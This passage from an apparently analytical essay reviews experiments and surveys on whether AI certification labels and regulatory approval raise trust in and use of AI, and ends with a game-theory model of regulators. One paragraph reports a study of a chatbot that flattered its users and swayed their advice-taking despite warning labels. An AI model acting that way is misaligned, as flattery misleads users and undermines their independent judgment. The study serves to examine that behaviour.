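These experiments improve on an earlier one in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), which had no comparison group. The researchers asked 302 Swiss adults to rate an AI, told them about a label, and asked them to rate the same AI again with the label. Some people may have raised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers expected.

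| Experiment | Use of AI | What changed | Effect on trust | Effect on choice or willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracic and colleagues | Diagnosing a rash | FDA approval | Similar pattern to choice | +11 percentage points |
| Zhu and colleagues | Detecting an irregular heartbeat | Statement of regulatory approval | +19 percentage points | +13 percentage points |
| de Almeida and colleagues | Judging applications | Label | +0.8 to +0.9 on a scale of 1 to 7 | +0.7 |
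| de Almeida and colleagues | Recommending music or series | Label | +0.8 to +1.0 on the same scale | +0.6 |
| Scharowski and colleagues | High-stakes, such as hiring | Label | +9 on a scale of 0 to 100 | +8 |
| Scharowski and colleagues | Low-stakes, such as route planning | Label | +7 on the same scale | +5 |

In all four, approval or a label raised both trust and stated willingness to use the AI. The first step in the adoption argument therefore holds when people know about the check and have little other information. The effects were moderate. In the rash experiment, participants chose an approved AI roughly 56 per cent of the time and an unapproved one 44 per cent. A certificate from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, did as well as the FDA's approval. The presence of a clinician added 18 percentage points, and an AI that outperformed specialists had a 33-point advantage over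 one that was worse than a general practitioner.

People who learned how well the AI performed had less need for a regulator's judgment of it. Patients in a real clinic would seldom have the performance figures, so approval might matter more there than it did in the experiment. But patients also seldom learn whether an AI has been approved. If approval adds 11 points among patients who know about it, and three in ten know, the average effect is only about 3 points.

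The rash experiment cannot show that approval would increase the total use of medical AI, because both visits in every pair involved AI and people had to pick one. The result is consistent with approval moving patients from one product to another without changing how many accept AI. The paired choices in the heartbeat experiment had the same limit, but in a second part patients rated one label at a time, and they again said they were more willing to use the device when they read that it had approval.

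In De Almeida and colleagues' large experiment, people's average intention to use the AI was 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 7 without a label and 4.0, the neutral midpoint, with one. The label therefore made people less reluctant on average, but not keen. Two earlier, smaller experiments had found increases of between 1.1 and 2.5 points, but the researchers had recruited those participants through social media and direct messages. The comparison group in the large experiment also read that their AI had *not* received a certificate, which sounds worse than hearing nothing, so part of the gap may be a penalty for lacking the label.

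### Whether labels work when more is at stake

Scharowski and colleagues found that the label helped more in high-stakes uses, and 63 per cent of their participants wanted labels most for those uses. Even so, participants trusted a labelled high-stakes AI less (58 out of 100) than an unlabelled low-stakes one (67). In the British experiment the label worked about equally well for job applications and music. Its effect on willingness to use the AI was slightly larger for job applications, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The sample was too small to rule out a label working twice as well when the stakes were high.

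The experiment on job applications has a further weakness as a test of adoption. Participants imagined themselves as applicants and said whether they would use such a system, but employers make that choice.

In all these studies, "high stakes" means a possible loss to the respondent, such as a missed job or a wrong diagnosis. None tested whether people would use a chatbot more if a regulator had checked that it could not help a stranger make a weapon. The rules for the most advanced models mainly address such dangers, so experiments on labels give almost no evidence on whether these rules would raise demand.

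### What people learn from a label

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals of approval generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but did raise it among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025), a median of 55 per cent of adults across 25 countries had at least some trust in their own country's ability to regulate AI, and 32 per cent did not. The share with some trust reached 89 per cent in India, so a government seal might raise trust in AI among many more people there than in a country where people doubt the regulator.

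The heartbeat experiment also suggests that official approval mostly reassures people who already understand and use the health system, and may have less effect on those a government most wants to reach. Approval made patients with good health literacy 20 points more likely to choose the device, but those with low literacy only 6 points more likely. The effect was 19 points among people who had had a medical check-up in the past year and 4 points among the rest. These comparisons are imprecise because they divide a sample of 340, and more than three-quarters of the patients had a university degree.

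People also respond more to whether a check exists than to how good it is. Zhu and colleagues varied whether the maker looked for faults in advance or waited for problems to appear. This difference is important for safety, but it had no detectable effect on trust or willingness to use the device. In Scharowski and colleagues' interviews, only two of 12 people understood "fair user interaction", one of the label's four headings, as its designers intended. Some worried that a label without figures on accuracy could lead to "blind trust".

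The label and the AI systems in the British experiments were fictional. Trust rose even though no expert had checked anything. Participants had no way of knowing this, so they were not foolish to believe the label, but a dishonest label would have raised trust just as much in the experiment.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advice, reviews earlier research on trust labels, which had mixed results. Seals on shopping websites increased trust in one study, while another found no effect, perhaps because people did not know what the labels meant. The paper also describes a "trust tipping point", a level of trustworthiness above which labels no longer increase trust. If this is right, labels mainly increase trust in less trustworthy systems.

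The word "trustworthy", which the EU chose for AI that meets its requirements, may have little effect by itself. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* compares how the two labels affect people's judgments of AI in cars. People who read "trustworthy" thought the technology would be easier to learn than people who read "reliable" did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they intended to use it.

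### Labels that lower trust

Labelling one AI can make people less willing to use another that has no label. In the British experiment, participants who had first seen a labelled AI rated their intention to use an unlabelled one at 3.0 on average, compared with 3.3 among people who had seen no labelled system. This fall was about half as large as the rise for the labelled AI.

Those two figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on a whole market. Suppose every system attracts equal interest, a label raises the intention to use a system by 0.64 points, and seeing labels on other systems lowers it by 0.29 points for each unlabelled system. Average intention then rises only if more than about three in ten systems have the label. Below that share, labelling makes people less willing to use AI overall. This drop would be sensible if the unlabelled systems were worse, but wasteful if their makers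 were merely too small to pay for an audit.

Disclosure rules can also reduce trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, apparently because using it seemed less legitimate. Other researchers found a similar penalty in news and mixed results in advertising. The AI Act requires some disclosures of this type. Lawmakers can defend them by arguing that people are entitled to know, but should not expect them to increase trust in those who comply.

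### High use alongside low trust

The second link, from trust to use, looks weak in the figures for AI as a whole. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 66 per cent of people used AI regularly but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it, so at least 20 per cent used it regularly without being willing to trust it. An American poll reported in NextShark's *Americans rely on AI but overwhelmingly want government regulation, survey finds* similarly found that nearly a third of people used AI tools every day and 16 per cent trusted them "a great deal". That is weaker evidence, because a company that sells a web browser ran the poll and "a great deal" is a demanding standard.

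Changes over time are even harder to reconcile with the adoption argument. Gillespie and colleagues compared their results with a 2022 survey of 17 countries, conducted before the release of ChatGPT, and found that people had come to trust AI less and worry about it more even as they used it more. This also counts against the view that using AI builds trust in it, though newspaper stories about AI could have lowered trust faster than experience raised it.

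Some AI use is hardly voluntary. An employer may build AI into software its staff must use, and a search engine may put an AI answer at the top of the page. People who scroll past that answer or read it with suspicion can still count as users. Others use AI because it is convenient. Someone who doubts a chatbot's accuracy may still prefer a quick answer that is usually right to an hour in a library.

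Low stakes probably matter most, because trust involves exposure to harm. A person who asks a chatbot to draft a birthday message, and reads it before sending, risks almost no harm. They can use the chatbot every week and truthfully say they do not trust AI, especially if the pollster's question makes them think of weapons or job losses. Their answer is poor evidence of whether they would rely on a chatbot for a birthday message, just as O'Neill could learn little from opinions of "teachers" about who should drive the minibus.

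In the Melbourne and KPMG study, two-thirds of the employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking it, and more than half said it had led them to make mistakes. These employees may distrust AI in principle and still act as if they trusted it. A rule that made their tools more accurate would protect them even if it did not change their opinions or how often they used AI.

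### What happens to behaviour when trust changes

Trust should matter more when people have a choice and something to lose, as with a medical test or an investment, but most of the experiments cannot show how much it matters. De Almeida and colleagues calculated that the label raised people's willingness to use AI by raising their trust. They assigned the labels at random, but not trust, which they measured in the same questionnaire as intention to use AI. A person who liked the look of the product may have given both high marks. The experiment therefore shows that the label affected both answers, but not whether the change in trust produced the change in intention.

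*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people interacted with a chatbot that flattered its users. A label stating that the chatbot was an AI made no detectable difference. Stronger labels, which warned that it tended to flatter, lowered trust and made people slightly less likely to say they would come back. These effects were small, at most about a fifth of the normal variation between people. The warnings did little to stop the chatbot's advice from swaying people, which is a reason to be careful with any study that measures only stated intentions.

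In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues randomly gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a vaccine. Some descriptions were vague and reassuring, and others were frank about the vaccine's good or bad features. Being told frankly about drawbacks made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in the health authorities.

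Vague reassurance did not increase people's willingness to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and made them more likely to believe conspiracy theories. Even an official who cared only about uptake therefore had no reason to use it. British ministers had chosen that kind of message when they called beef "perfectly safe".

When officials admitted a vaccine's faults, people in the experiment trusted the officials more but were less willing to accept the vaccine. Both reactions were reasonable, because the admission was evidence that the officials were honest and that the vaccine had faults. Defenders of the adoption argument often assume that trust in a regulator will carry over to the product it regulates. That may happen when the regulator has good news, but honesty about bad news increases trust in the regulator and reduces use of the product.

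Petersen and colleagues thought trust was worth protecting because authorities would need it later in the pandemic and afterwards. That is plausible, since warnings and reassurances are useful only if people believe them, but an experiment that records immediate answers cannot test it. Candour is also not always worth a drop in uptake. Vaccination saved many lives, so people who hesitated over minor side effects could have lost more than they gained. Officials could reduce that loss by stating the benefits as frankly as the drawbacks.

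### A model of users, companies and regulators

Experiments show how people react to a regulator's approval, but not whether the regulator has an incentive to do its job. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, studied that incentive with a mathematical model. Users choose whether to trust an AI system, which in the model means using it. Companies choose whether to pay the cost of making their AI safe, and regulators choose whether to pay the cost of enforcing the rules.

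The model comes from evolutionary game theory. Players copy members of their own group who are doing better, rather than calculating the best move in advance, so successful choices tend to spread. Companies and regulators both benefit when people use AI. Users benefit from a safe system, but an unsafe one benefits them less or harms them.

Invented figures show how this works. Suppose a user gains 4 from a safe system and loses 2 from an unsafe one. A company earns 4 when somebody uses its system, pays 1 to make it safe, and pays a fine of 3 if it is unsafe and the regulator enforces the rules. A regulator gains 2 when somebody uses the system and pays 1 to enforce the rules. If the user goes ahead, the results are:

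| Regulator | Company's system | User | Company | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforces the rules | Safe | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Enforces the rules | Unsafe | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Does not enforce | Safe | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Does not enforce | Unsafe | −2 | 4 | 2 |

If users trust everybody, a lax regulator gets a payoff of 2 and a diligent one gets 1. Regulators copy the lax ones until none enforce the rules. Companies then earn 4 from unsafe systems and 3 from safe ones, so they stop paying for safety. Users lose 2 each time they use an unsafe system and stop using AI. Users, companies and regulators all end with a payoff of 0, although all three would have gained if the regulators had enforced the rules.

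If users can tell which regulators do their job, and use AI only under those, a lax regulator gets nothing because nobody uses the systems it oversees. A diligent one still gets 1, so diligence spreads among regulators. Companies now earn 3 from safe systems and 1 from unsafe ones, so they make theirs safe, and users gain 4. This is the paper's main result, and it holds only if enforcement is not too expensive. If enforcing the rules cost the regulator 3 instead of 1, it would lose by doing its job even if every user could tell that it did.

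Alalawi and colleagues found that governments can also keep regulators diligent by rewarding those that do well. Some companies then make safe systems and some users trust them, as long as AI is not too risky for users.

The result assumes, among other things, that users find out without effort whether a regulator is effective. In the invented example, checking brings no extra gain once every regulator is diligent. If checking took any effort, users who skipped it would then do slightly better, others would copy them, and lax regulators could return. Users could therefore become less vigilant after a long period without accidents, even though their vigilance had helped to prevent accidents.

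Users in the model also learn from bad results, which harm the users themselves. People could not learn this way from beef that killed people years after they ate it, or from an AI that harms somebody else. The model also treats trust and use as the same choice, so it can't represent someone who uses a chatbot every day without trusting it.

The model's most important assumption may be that the regulator gains from use. The old farm ministry had a similar interest in beef sales, but the model's regulator enforces strictly because users abandon a lax one. The ministry kept its doubts private, so shoppers could not punish it until 1996. Whether a stake in adoption makes a regulator stricter or more secretive depends on what outsiders can see.

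The experiments suggest that people can meet only part of this condition. People distinguished between institutions, since an FDA approval had a larger effect than a local hospital's certificate, and seals worked for those who trusted the issuer. But people hardly responded to whether a maker looked for faults or waited for them to appear. A well-known regulator could therefore keep the public's trust for years after its checks had become lax, unless auditors, journalists or rival experts inspected its work and the public heard what they found.
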